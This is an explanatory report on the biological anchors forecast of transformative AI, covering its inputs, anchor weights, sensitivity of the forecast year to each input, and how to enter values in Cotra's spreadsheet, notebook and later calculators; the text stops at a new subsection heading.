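# Which inputs move the biological anchors forecast of transformative AI, and by how much

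## What the forecast computes and which inputs it takes

The biological anchors forecast estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would affect the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra built the forecast at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risks, and presented it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Her best guess is a 50% chance of TAI by around 2050. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and machine learning, wrote in a 2022 explainer that the result had, anecdotally, already informed AI governance work and had probably swayed many safety researchers.

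The forecast year depends on a couple of dozen inputs, some of which are guesses. When Cotra posted the report in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were very much in flux and that she had not settled many of the inputs.

In an interview with Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra defined TAI more exactly as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. To have something she could price, she pictured a single trained model that would cause this speedup, with many copies in use everywhere.

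### Requirement against budget

For each year, the forecast compares the computation needed to train a transformative model (the training requirement) with the most computation a developer can buy for a single training run. Both are measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). The amount a developer can buy is the money spent on the run multiplied by the FLOP per dollar.

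Nobody knows the requirement, so Cotra gives it as a probability distribution. She first asks what training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Her answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Better algorithms then push the whole distribution down over time, while cheaper hardware and bigger budgets push the affordable amount up. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that the largest run of that year can pay for. In symbols:

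P(t) = Σ wᵢ · Gᵢ( S(t) × C(t) × Aᵢ(t) )

Each i is one of six hypotheses about the requirement, which Cotra calls anchors, and wᵢ is the probability she gives it. Gᵢ(x) is the share of that anchor's 2020 distribution at or below x FLOP. S is the spending on the largest run, C is FLOP per dollar, and Aᵢ is the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement so far. The product inside the brackets is the effective compute of the largest run, which is its physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

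Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary from 2021, estimated that training a model somewhat larger than a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars at the time, far more than all the wealth in the world.

The model estimates when a training run for a transformative system will become affordable, not when such a system will be deployed. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI could arrive sooner if a collection of specialised models could do the work before any single model could, or later if developers had enough computation but lacked suitable data and training environments. She thought this added considerable uncertainty, though less than the 22 orders of magnitude already in the model.

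### The six anchors

Four of the six anchors start from the speed at which the brain computes. Cotra's central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly one operation each time a synapse fires. She then supposes that a network built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much (the efficiency multiplier), or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words, about what a person reads in a second.

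From there Cotra gets to a training bill with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is the number of its parameters, the values that training sets. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train the model, which grows with the model's size. Cotra's central value for the exponent α is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model must process before it is clear whether a change to it helped or hurt.

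Cotra gives the example of a network with 3 × 10⁹ parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, that runs at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Developers want to train it to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does, and each attempt lasts one subjective hour. With K at 1,700, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra found it unsurprising that nobody had paid that much for a model that learns video games.

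Cotra calls the horizon length of a transformative model "my biggest source of uncertainty", so she splits the plausible range into three and treats each part as a separate anchor. These three neural network anchors all assume a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the number a present-day architecture using that much compute would have.

- Short horizon: one subjective second to about 17 minutes. This fits a world in which learning to predict what comes next accounts for most of the cost of training, and longer skills follow cheaply.
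- Medium horizon: 17 minutes to about 12 days. Cotra considers this the likeliest of the six, because tasks with a horizon of hours or days seem to her much more valuable than tasks with a horizon of seconds.
- Long horizon: about 12 days to 32 years. Here training has to produce abilities that natural selection worked on over whole generations, above all the ability to learn new skills quickly.

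The other three anchors are biological in a more literal way.

- Genome: the same running speed as the neural network anchors and horizons of a year or more, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸.
- Lifetime: the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cotra raises a thousandfold because artificial systems learn less efficiently than children.
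- Evolution: all the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons.

| Anchor | Median 2020 training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | above the evolution anchor | 10% |

Cotra cuts off the low end of these distributions before she combines them. She argues that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have built TAI, because DeepMind had used about that much on AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. She gives amounts below 10²³ a probability of zero and discounts those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller discounts for larger amounts. The cut removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor, 10% of the short-horizon one, and very little of the rest. It also raises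 the lifetime median to 10²⁸ FLOP, from the 10²⁷ given by multiplying 10²⁴ by a thousand.

The last row of the table covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra cannot say by how much, so she conservatively assumes that in this case TAI does not arrive this century. This caps the forecast probability at 90%, however far hardware and algorithms progress.

Some summaries of the report give figures that differ from these. Epoch AI gives the short and long horizons weights of 15% and 20%, the reverse of those in Cotra's text, and some of its medians differ from hers by a factor of ten. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarised the draft soon after its release, cautioned that its numbers might already be out of date.

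### Baseline inputs and what comes out

The remaining inputs describe how the requirement falls and the budget grows. Cotra starts these projections in 2025 because she expected spending to jump between 2020 and 2025 and to grow more slowly afterwards. The baseline forecast uses her best guesses from 2020.

| Input | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Halving time of the requirement, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor |
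| Algorithmic ceiling (largest total reduction) | differs by anchor |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | about 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years |
| Hardware ceiling | about six orders of magnitude of further improvement |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Doubling time of that cost after 2025 | 2 years |
| Spending ceiling | 1% of the largest economy's annual output |
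| Growth of that economy | 3% a year |

The following figures for 2050 are this report's own calculations, not outputs that Cotra published. US output was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% annual growth, the spending ceiling of 1% of output would be roughly $510 billion in 2050. Spending that starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years reaches the ceiling in about 2042, so the ceiling sets the 2050 budget. After ten halvings in the price of compute since 2025, a dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which makes the largest run about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every three years from 2025, the requirement falls by a factor of about 320 by 2050, which brings effective compute close to 7 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

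That is about twice the median of the medium-horizon anchor. The three anchors that require less compute carry 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon weight adds another 15%, which gives a probability of around 50%. This estimate is crude because it counts those three anchors as entirely affordable when some of their upper tails are not, and it ignores the lower tails of the anchors that require more compute. The first error raises the estimate and the second lowers it, and the result is close to the forecast's actual figure.

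*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament. The baseline gives a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The 2100 figure is well below the curve's 90% cap because parts of the long-horizon and evolution distributions exceed the compute available even then.

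Sources give different median years for the forecast. Epoch AI reports that the probability of transformative AI reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and Scott Alexander repeats both years in his essay *Biological Anchors*. Cotra gives the median as 2050, which Epoch AI says is rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision. Karnofsky rounds up instead and writes "~50%" by 2055.

All of these describe the same curve, which stands at 46% in 2050. It would reach 50% by 2052 at its average pace over the previous twenty years (1.9 points a year), or by 2056 at its average pace over the following fifty (0.64 points a year). Because the curve flattens gradually, it crosses 50% somewhere between those dates, and 2053, the other year quoted for the baseline, fits as well as 2052. A difference of two or three years between sources therefore reflects rounding, not a changed input. These crossing dates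 are also this report's own calculations.

A second kind of mismatch probably comes from an adjustment Cotra made by hand. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* takes a probability of 18% by 2036 from the last part of her report, for the best-guess run, which is between the conservative and aggressive ones. But Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that her bottom line from the exercise was roughly 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She thought the model overstates the chances of TAI in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation can delay it, and understates them in the long term, when researchers will probably have found other routes to it.

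### Size, rate and ceiling

The inputs act on the year in three different ways.

The weights on the anchors, the horizon length, the efficiency multiplier and the estimate of the brain's computing speed set the size of the training requirement. They therefore determine how many orders of magnitude separate it from the compute that the starting budget can buy. A billion dollars in 2025 buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, which is almost eight orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon median (own arithmetic). The two starting levels in the table, dollars and FLOP per dollar in 2025, belong in the same group because multiplying either by ten narrows the gap as much as dividing the requirement by ten. For dollars, this holds only until spending reaches its ceiling.

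Other inputs set the rate at which the gap closes. The halving times for algorithms and hardware and the doubling time for spending determine how many years each order of magnitude takes. Their effect builds up over time, so a slightly slower rate matters a great deal to a forecast for 2080 but hardly at all to one for 2030.

The forecast also takes ceilings on spending, hardware and algorithms as inputs. A ceiling has no effect until the trend reaches it, but after that it can dominate the forecast. In the worked example, the budget grows by 41% a year until about 2042 and by 3% a year afterwards. Raising the spending ceiling would therefore increase the probability for 2050 without changing the probability for 2035.

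A sensitivity analysis measures how much the inputs affect the forecast. The analyst changes one or more inputs, keeps the rest at their baseline values, reruns the model and records how much the output changes. The output is usually the median year in which transformative AI arrives, and sometimes the probability that it arrives by a fixed date.

How much an input appears to move the forecast depends on the range the analyst tries for it. Multiplying the horizon length by ten raises the neural network requirements by one order of magnitude, and dividing the FLOP per dollar by ten lowers effective compute by the same factor. But Cotra finds every horizon from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude, and nobody is that unsure about the price of computation. Horizon length can therefore seem to matter only moderately when every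 input is changed by a factor of ten, yet largely determine the forecast when each input is varied across its plausible range.

The result also depends on the values of the other inputs. Hadshar notes that if the training requirement is low enough, timelines stay very short even with the tournament's much slower forecasts for hardware and spending. Among the inputs her comparison could test, spending growth made the most difference to the output. She could not test the size of the training requirement because the tournament had not asked about it.

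## Converting a change in an input into years by hand

You can come close to reproducing the forecast by dividing the gap between available and required compute by the rate at which available compute grows. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes Cotra's method this way. The same division gives a rough estimate of how many years a change to any input moves the forecast. The rates and dates below are this report's own calculations unless they are attributed to a named source.

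### From growth rates to years

If the training requirement were a single number instead of a distribution, a developer could afford the run once effective compute reached that number. Taking base-ten logarithms turns the product of the three factors of effective compute into a sum, so the remaining gap can be measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). With the 2025 budget of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a requirement of 4 × 10³¹ FLOP would leave a gap of five OOM.

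A quantity that doubles every T years grows by 0.301/T OOM a year, because 0.301 is the base-ten logarithm of two. A price that halves every T years closes the gap at the same speed. This gives the rule:

years = gap in 2025 / (0.301/T_price + 0.301/T_spending + 0.301/T_algorithms)

| Input | Halving or doubling time | OOM per year | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | 2.5 years | 0.120 | 1.32x |
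| Spending on the largest run | 2 years | 0.151 | 1.41x |
| Algorithms | 3 years | 0.100 | 1.26x |
| All together | about 10 months | 0.371 | 2.35x |

Rates in OOM per year can be added together, unlike halving times. Spending contributes about 41% of the total, hardware 32% and algorithms 27%. The three-year halving time for algorithms is a compromise, since Cotra uses 2 to 3.5 years depending on the anchor. With 2 years the total would be 0.421 OOM per year, and with 3.5 years it would be 0.357.

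On these inputs, effective compute grows about 2.35-fold a year. Published figures vary. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (Crox, 2025) gives about 2.5x for the original version of a related model by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI on AI research, and contrasts this with roughly 12x in data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson both expect 3.6x.

The 3.6x figure is hard to reconcile with Cotra's inputs. The essay puts the forecast's algorithmic progress at 30% a year, so physical compute would have to grow 2.8-fold a year to reach 3.6x, but Cotra's spending and price inputs give only 1.87-fold. The essay also uses 3.6x for the growth of physical compute in Epoch AI's data, so its figure for Cotra is probably a slip.

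### Two years or two and a half

Sources also disagree about how long spending takes to double after 2025. Epoch AI gives 2 years, while Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the value in Cotra's model.

Cotra's reasoning, which Hadshar quotes at length, supports the lower number. Cotra guessed that by 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model, and that the project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run. She therefore estimated about $100 billion for the final run, up from $1 billion in 2025, and called that a doubling time of about two years. A hundredfold increase in 15 years is a doubling every 2.26 years, which rounds to two at the nearest whole year. The source of the 2.5 figure is unclear.

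This section therefore uses a doubling time of two years, but the choice makes almost no difference to the median. With the slower doubling, spending reaches its ceiling in about 2047 instead of 2042. By 2052 the budget is the same in both cases. The slower doubling matters most for a requirement that would otherwise become affordable around 2042, and it delays even that by only about a year and a half.

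### What an order of magnitude is worth

Until spending reaches its ceiling, the total rate is 0.371 OOM a year, so each order of magnitude takes about 2.7 years. After that, the budget grows with the economy at 3% (0.013 OOM) a year, and the total rate drops to 0.234 OOM a year.

Cotra also caps the improvement from better algorithms, at three OOM for the medium-horizon anchor, which takes 30 years to reach at a three-year halving time. Hardware improvement reaches its cap after about six OOM, or 50 years.

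| Period | What closes the gap | OOM per year | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2042 | Spending, hardware and algorithms | 0.371 | 2.7 |
| 2042 to 2055 | Hardware, algorithms and economic growth | 0.234 | 4.3 |
| 2055 to 2075 | Hardware and economic growth | 0.133 | 7.5 |
| After 2075 | Economic growth alone | 0.013 | 78 |

A median year can also be used to work out the gap it implies. For a median of 2052, the gap closes by 6.4 OOM in the first 17.3 years and by another 2.3 in the remaining 9.7, so it must have been about 8.7 OOM in 2025. That means a requirement of about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Without any ceilings, the same gap would close in a little over 23 years, by 2048, so the spending ceiling adds almost four years.

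The table also shows how large a gap can close this century. By 2075 the total is about 12 OOM, and a further 25 years of economic growth adds only a third of an OOM. A requirement much above 10³⁹ FLOP would stay out of reach this century unless algorithms could improve by more than three OOM. Cotra allows four OOM of algorithmic improvement for the long horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor, the most demanding ones.

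### Why delays are larger than advances

Raising the requirement adds more years than lowering it by the same amount removes, because progress slows each time it reaches a ceiling. The table starts from the implied gap of 8.7 OOM and a median of 2052.

| Change in the requirement | If it is lower | If it is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2048 (4 years earlier) | 2057 (5 years later) |
| 100-fold | 2043 (9 years earlier) | 2065 (13 years later) |
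| 1,000-fold | 2040 (12 years earlier) | 2072 (20 years later) |
| 10,000-fold | 2038 (14 years earlier) | After 2100 |

Raising Cotra's compute requirement by a factor of ten delays affordability by only about a year more than lowering it by the same factor brings it forward. The gap is much larger for a factor of 10,000. Lowering the requirement that much makes the compute affordable 14 years sooner, while raising it that much means the compute doesn't become affordable this century, at least if the algorithmic ceiling is three orders of magnitude.

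This also means that averaging forecasters' years gives a different answer from averaging their requirements. If one forecaster's requirement is a thousand times lower than Cotra's and another's is a thousand times higher, their average in OOM equals Cotra's, which gives 2052, but the average of their two years is 2056.

The published output is lopsided in the same direction. The baseline takes about 20 years to go from a 10% probability to 50%, and Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* puts the 75% mark at about 2085, 33 years after the 50% mark. The ceilings explain only part of this, because the curve would also flatten if the anchors put less probability on each additional OOM at the high end.

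The same conversion works for the starting budget. If the largest run in 2025 cost $100 million instead of $1 billion, the gap would be one OOM wider at first. But the spending ceiling would be the same, and the smaller budget, doubling every two years, would reach it in about 2050, so a 2052 median would not change. A tenfold error in FLOP per dollar, however, would persist until hardware reached its own ceiling.

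### What a change in speed does

A change to the requirement shifts the date by a number of years that depends on which ceilings apply at the time. A change to the growth rate scales the whole wait: under the rule, multiplying the total rate by k divides the number of years by k.

If every growth rate in the model were 20% higher, including the economy's, and the ceilings started at the same levels, the model would reach each ceiling proportionately sooner. The wait from 2025 would fall by four and a half years, from 27 to 22.5, which gives a median of about 2047 or 2048. If every rate were 20% lower, the wait would grow by nearly seven years, to almost 34, and the median would be about 2059.

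The number of years a speedup saves depends on the size of the gap, unlike the effect of changing the requirement. With a gap of three OOM, the whole wait is only eight years, so a 20% speedup saves only about 1.3 years. Dividing the requirement by ten would save 2.7 years whether the gap is three OOM or five.

An analyst usually changes one rate at a time, and the effect depends on that input's share of the total rate. For example, a gap of five OOM closes in 13.5 years on the baseline inputs. If the halving time for algorithms falls from 3 years to 1.5, algorithms progress twice as fast, but the total rate rises only from 0.371 to 0.472 OOM a year. The gap then closes in 10.6 years, which is 21% less time.

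Hobbhahn criticises the model for using fixed values for the halving times of hardware and algorithms, and would prefer distributions that change over time. When the rate is uncertain, using a single best guess makes the average wait look too short and hides the chance of a wait much shorter than average. For example, if the total rate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.50 OOM a year, a gap of five OOM takes either 20 or 10 years, an average of 15. Putting the average rate of 0.375 into the formula gives only 13.3 years.

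### Testing the rule against the model

One published run is a good test because it changes all the rates at once. Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting) and left the distribution of requirements unchanged. These forecasts imply a price halving time of 4.1 years, a spending doubling time of 8.4 years and an algorithmic halving time of 1.6 years. The starting budget is also much smaller, at $35 million with 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

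In the hand calculation, the smaller budget widens the gap from 8.7 OOM to 9.9. The gap closes at 0.297 OOM a year until about 2041, when algorithms reach their three-OOM ceiling, and at 0.109 OOM a year afterwards. Spending never gets near its own ceiling. The first 16 years close 4.7 OOM and the remaining 5.2 take another 47 years, which gives 2088. Hadshar reports about 2090 from the full model. The two dates are close for a shift of almost 40 years, but one case doesn't show that the rule works as well for other changes.

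The rule is less accurate when used to calculate a date from scratch. The obvious requirement to use is the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which should be near the middle of the whole distribution. The gap is then 7.9 OOM and the rule gives 2048 or 2049, about four years before the model's median. One likely reason is that the hand calculation keeps the spending doubling time at two years until the ceiling and then changes it abruptly, whereas Hadshar describes Cotra's doubling time as lengthening as spending approaches the ceiling. Starting from the published median and calculating only the change avoids most of this error.

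The results also depend on the three-year halving time for algorithms. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra uses two years, which brings algorithms to their three-OOM ceiling in about 2045, well before the median. A 2052 median then implies a gap of 9.0 OOM, and a tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by more than seven years in either direction. This version gives 2091 for the superforecasters' inputs, so that test can't be used to choose between the two halving times. Near the baseline median, a one-OOM change in the requirement therefore moves the date by between four and seven and a half years, and the figures in the table of delays and advances are at the low end of that range.

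The most serious limitation is that the real model contains six anchors, and many changes affect only some of them. Let m be the median requirement of the combined distribution, measured in OOM, and suppose anchor i moves up by a small amount δᵢ. The median then moves by approximately:

Δm = Σ wᵢ gᵢ(m) δᵢ / Σ wᵢ gᵢ(m)

Here gᵢ(m) is the anchor's probability density at the median, or how much of its probability lies close to that point, and wᵢ is its weight, as before. If every anchor moves by one OOM, the median does too, and the hand calculation needs no correction. If only the medium-horizon anchor moves, and it accounts for half of the probability near the median, the median moves by half an OOM. The evolution anchor is centred almost six OOM above the median, so raising it by another OOM would change the median year very little.

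The rule does not include the anchor weights, so estimating the effect of changing them requires the full model. Moving weight from one anchor to another changes the shape of the combined distribution, and the size of the effect depends on the tails of all six anchor distributions. The rule also gives only a median year, so the full model is needed to calculate how a change in the inputs affects the probability of TAI by 2030 or 2036.

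## Entering your own values in the spreadsheet, the notebook and later calculators

The hand calculation only approximates the full model, which Cotra published in two parts. A Python notebook works out how much computation training would take under each anchor, and a spreadsheet imports the results and calculates when a developer could afford that much computation. If you only want to change weights, growth rates, prices or ceilings, you can skip the notebook. Worked figures in this section are this report's own calculations unless attributed to a named source.

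### The spreadsheet

Along with her report, Cotra released a template spreadsheet, *When required computation may be affordable*, and three completed versions with her best-guess, conservative and aggressive inputs. A copy of the best-guess version is a better starting point than the blank template, which gives all six anchors the same weight, assumes that at least one of them is right, and includes no improvement in algorithms. The template still looks ready to use because its hardware and spending cells already contain the baseline values.

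Some cells apply to the whole model. They set the first and last year of the projection (2025 and 2100), the FLOP a dollar buys at the start, how long the price of compute takes to halve, and the most FLOP a dollar can ever buy (10²⁴). They also set the starting cost of the largest training run, how long that cost takes to double, the spending ceiling and the growth of national output. The probability that every anchor is too low has two cells, one for 2025 and one for 2100, so you can vary it over time.

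The remaining inputs have one column for each anchor.

| Input for each anchor | Unit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the requirement as of 2025 | OOM, positive or negative | Moves the anchor's whole distribution up or down |
| Weight | Any positive number | Sets the anchor's share of the probability |
| Halving time | Years | Sets how fast algorithms cut the requirement after 2025 |
| Maximum improvement by 2100 | OOM | Sets the algorithmic ceiling |

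You can use the first row both to adjust an anchor if you disagree with Cotra and to add any algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2025. The imported distributions describe 2020 algorithms and the halving times only take effect in 2025, so neither covers that progress. With a halving time of 2.5 years, the shift for those five years is −0.6 OOM.

The weights don't have to add up to one, because the spreadsheet rescales them. As a result, an anchor can easily end up with a different probability from the one you intended. If you raise the short-horizon weight from 20 to 40 and leave the others alone, the six weights add up to 110. The spreadsheet scales them to fill the 90% left after the residual, so the short-horizon anchor gets about 33% and the medium-horizon anchor falls from 30% to under 25%. To give the short horizon 40%, you would have to enter 56. You can check the resulting probabilities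 in the row below the weights.

A user may also hold a view that the spreadsheet has no cell for. A comment under *Draft report on AI timelines* gives the example of a person who thinks data, not computation, is the bottleneck. They can move much of the probability towards very high computation requirements and replace the algorithmic trend with a guess about how fast data collection will improve, though the commenter admits that the output will be more boring.

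### The notebook and its link to Elicit

You change the quantities in Cotra's formula for training FLOP, such as the running speed F, the parameter count P and the horizon length H, in the notebook. F and P are linked by the number of FLOP the model performs per parameter per second. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. Cotra expects a transformative model to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, judging by human reading speeds, reaction times and how often synapses fire. From the range these two estimates give, she picks about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, slightly towards the high end, because researchers would want to keep the parameter count down to save on data.

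Making the model ten times more computationally demanding therefore also gives it ten times as many parameters. With α at 0.8, the training requirement for the three neural network anchors rises by about 1.8 OOM. The genome anchor has a fixed parameter count, so its requirement rises by only one OOM, and the lifetime and evolution anchors don't use F. To reproduce this change in the spreadsheet, you would enter +1.8 for the neural network anchors, +1 for the genome anchor and 0 for the other two.

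The notebook is better for large downward shifts. In the spreadsheet, a shift of −2 also moves Cotra's cutoff from 10²³ to 10²¹ FLOP, so the forecast includes amounts of compute that she had ruled out.

Ought, a research organisation, worked with Cotra to connect the model to Elicit, then Ought's forecasting platform, so that users could see other people's estimates. The notebook plotted a user's forecast next to those of Cotra, Tom Davidson and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, with notes on their reasons.

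Hobbhahn published his adapted notebook and spreadsheets with *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, and they serve as a worked example of a full substitution. He tried to change as few parameters as possible, and he warns that he may have modified Cotra's code incorrectly, which is a risk for anyone who edits the notebook.

### Calculators that change the model

Three later calculators still compare a requirement with growing effective compute, but each changes some of the machinery.

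Epoch AI released the Direct Approach calculator in May 2023. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* explains that the calculator replaces the biological anchors with an estimate based on neural scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. The inputs in that comparison, which Hadshar also wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, include the cost of the largest run in 2023, the yearly growth in spending, the rate of algorithmic progress and the extra hardware gains from chips designed for AI workloads. Users enter the growth rates as ranges, which partly addresses Hobbhahn's complaint about fixed halving times.

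The calculator draws random samples, so its output changes a little each time it runs. A shift of a year or two between single runs may be due to random sampling alone. Hadshar averaged five runs for each result. Three of roughly fifty runs gave a median after 2100, decades away from the others, and she excluded them after Epoch AI's staff agreed that they were probably a glitch.

Davidson's takeoff model, for which Epoch AI built an online playground, keeps a requirement measured in 2020 FLOP but calculates the rates of progress itself, so a user can't simply copy Cotra's steady halving times across. In the model, hardware and algorithms improve in response to research spending, and AI systems speed up that research as they learn to do more of it. The most important new input is the "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive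 tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000. The model's outputs are the date of full automation and the time it takes to get there from 20%. Lowering the requirement makes the date earlier and the time shorter.

The AI Futures Model, published in 2025 by a group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, departs further from the biological anchors. It sets the compute requirement by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Users can choose whether that length grows exponentially, or faster or slower than exponentially. They can also change the other parameters, many of which the group calls intuitive guesses. The model's first milestone is an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff, which is a narrower achievement than TAI, so different inputs don't fully explain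 the gap between its median and Cotra's.

### Running a substitution

It helps to write down the values you intend to enter, and your reasons for them, before you enter any. The model has enough uncertain inputs that a determined user could get a median of 2030 or 2050, and you learn nothing by adjusting them until the year looks right.

The next step is to run the tool with its default inputs and compare the result with the published one. This shows whether an old notebook or website still works and still has its original defaults.

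| Tool | Published result to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Cotra's best-guess spreadsheet | 10% by 2031 or 2032, 50% by about 2052, 75% by about 2085 |
| Direct Approach | Median of 2036, with 70% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Median of about 2040 for AGI |
| AI Futures Model | 2032 for full coding automation, at its 2025 release |

A mismatch of a year or two in Cotra's spreadsheet is probably due to rounding. If Davidson's model returns a date around 2030, someone has probably updated its inputs, since newer data on compute and algorithms bring its median forward to about then.

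Once the baseline matches, you can change one input and record the years in which the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 75%. All three are useful because the 10% year depends heavily on starting values, while the 75% year depends more on ceilings and on the residual. You'll need to restore each input before changing the next, which is easiest if you make each change in a fresh copy of the baseline sheet.

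Once you have changed each input alone, you can change several together. The separate effects rarely add up to the joint one. In the hand calculation, a requirement 100 times lower moves the median from 2052 to 2043, and a halving time for algorithms of 1.5 years instead of 3 moves it to 2050. These separate effects add up to about 11 years, but making both changes at once moves the median 13 years earlier, to 2039. Faster algorithmic progress alone has little effect because it reaches its ceiling of three orders of magnitude in 2040, well before the median. With the lower requirement, the run becomes affordable before progress reaches that ceiling.

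### Errors in the entries

A wrong residual is easy to miss because the curve still looks sensible. If you leave it at zero, as in the blank template, every probability in the baseline rises by a ninth. The 10% year hardly changes and the median moves about three years earlier, to around 2049, but the 75% year moves at least ten years earlier. The probability for 2100 rises from 78% to about 87%. Your own script can make the opposite mistake if it doesn't rescale the weights. For example, if they add up to 80% after you set aside 10%, the curve will never rise above 80%. You can check for either mistake by making sure the weights and the residual add up to one. Hobbhahn's three alternative sets of weights each add up to 90%, like Cotra's, which leaves 10% for the residual.

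Hardware prices cause trouble because shops sell chips, whereas the spreadsheet needs the amount of computation that a dollar buys. The forecasting tournament in Hadshar's comparison asked for the lowest price of a given computing speed on a widely used processor, and she had to convert the answers into FLOP per dollar. The conversion needs the chip's working life and the share of its top speed that training achieves:

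FLOP per dollar = speed × share used × lifetime in seconds / price

For example, a $10,000 chip with a top speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that runs for three years at a third of that speed provides about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to Cotra's figure for 2025. If you leave out the lifetime and enter speed per dollar, the result is more than seven OOM too low and the median falls after 2100. Entering a retail price is a less obvious mistake, because the spreadsheet needs the price that the developer of the largest run pays for chips suited to that run. If a large buyer pays half the retail price, the entry is 0.3 OOM too low and the median is a little over a year too late.

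Entering a rate measured on one narrow benchmark produces no visible error, so the only way to catch the problem is to try a rate from another source. The tournament's question about algorithms was about efficiency at classifying images from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* calls it "a bit of a stretch" to turn those answers into a halving time for TAI that holds until 2100. Hardware rates have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds that computing speed per dollar doubles every 2.07 years for the chips usually found in machine learning research but every 2.95 years for the top chips at any given time. If both rates continue from 2025 to 2052, the resulting projections differ by 1.2 OOM, enough to move the median by about five years.

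The Direct Approach calculator has a similar problem, because the width of a range matters as well as its centre. Epoch AI's ranges cover 80% of the probability, whereas the tournament's run from the median 5th-percentile forecast to the median 95th-percentile one, so Hadshar cautions that they are not directly comparable. If you enter a 90% range in a field meant for an 80% range, the calculator overstates your uncertainty by about 28%, assuming a normal or lognormal distribution. It is also safer to copy the defaults from the calculator itself, because Hadshar's post gives Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress as 0.21 to 0.65 OOM a year in some places and 0.35 to 0.75 in another.

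Starting values and growth rates often come from the same argument, so changing one may mean changing the other. Cotra's doubling time for spending, for example, comes from her guess that the cost of the largest run would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to roughly $100 billion in 2040, which is a doubling every 2.26 years, rounded to two. If you think the largest run cost only $100 million in 2025 but still expect $100 billion by 2040, spending has to double every year and a half. With a two-year doubling time, it would reach only $18 billion. The sign of this mistake is that the 10% year moves by almost three years while the median doesn't change, because spending still reaches its ceiling before 2052. Similarly, if you set the start year to 2027 but keep the values for 2025, the model leaves out two years of growth in hardware, spending and algorithms.

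If a change has no effect at all, a ceiling may be the reason. In the blank template, maximum improvement is set to zero, and halving times have no effect until you raise it. In the baseline, if you cut the medium-horizon anchor's halving time from two years to one, algorithms reach their three-OOM ceiling in 2035 instead of 2045, but the anchor's requirement in 2052 is the same either way. The hardware ceiling is a fixed number of FLOP per dollar, so changing the starting price doesn't move it. If you make computation ten times cheaper in 2025, hardware reaches the ceiling about eight years sooner, but by the late 2070s the change makes no difference.

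## Changing the weights on the anchors

Cotra calls her weights debatable and expects people with different intuitions to choose different ones. The effect of new weights on the median depends on which anchors gain weight and which lose it. The years and percentages below are this report's calculations, except where a source is named.

### Each anchor on its own

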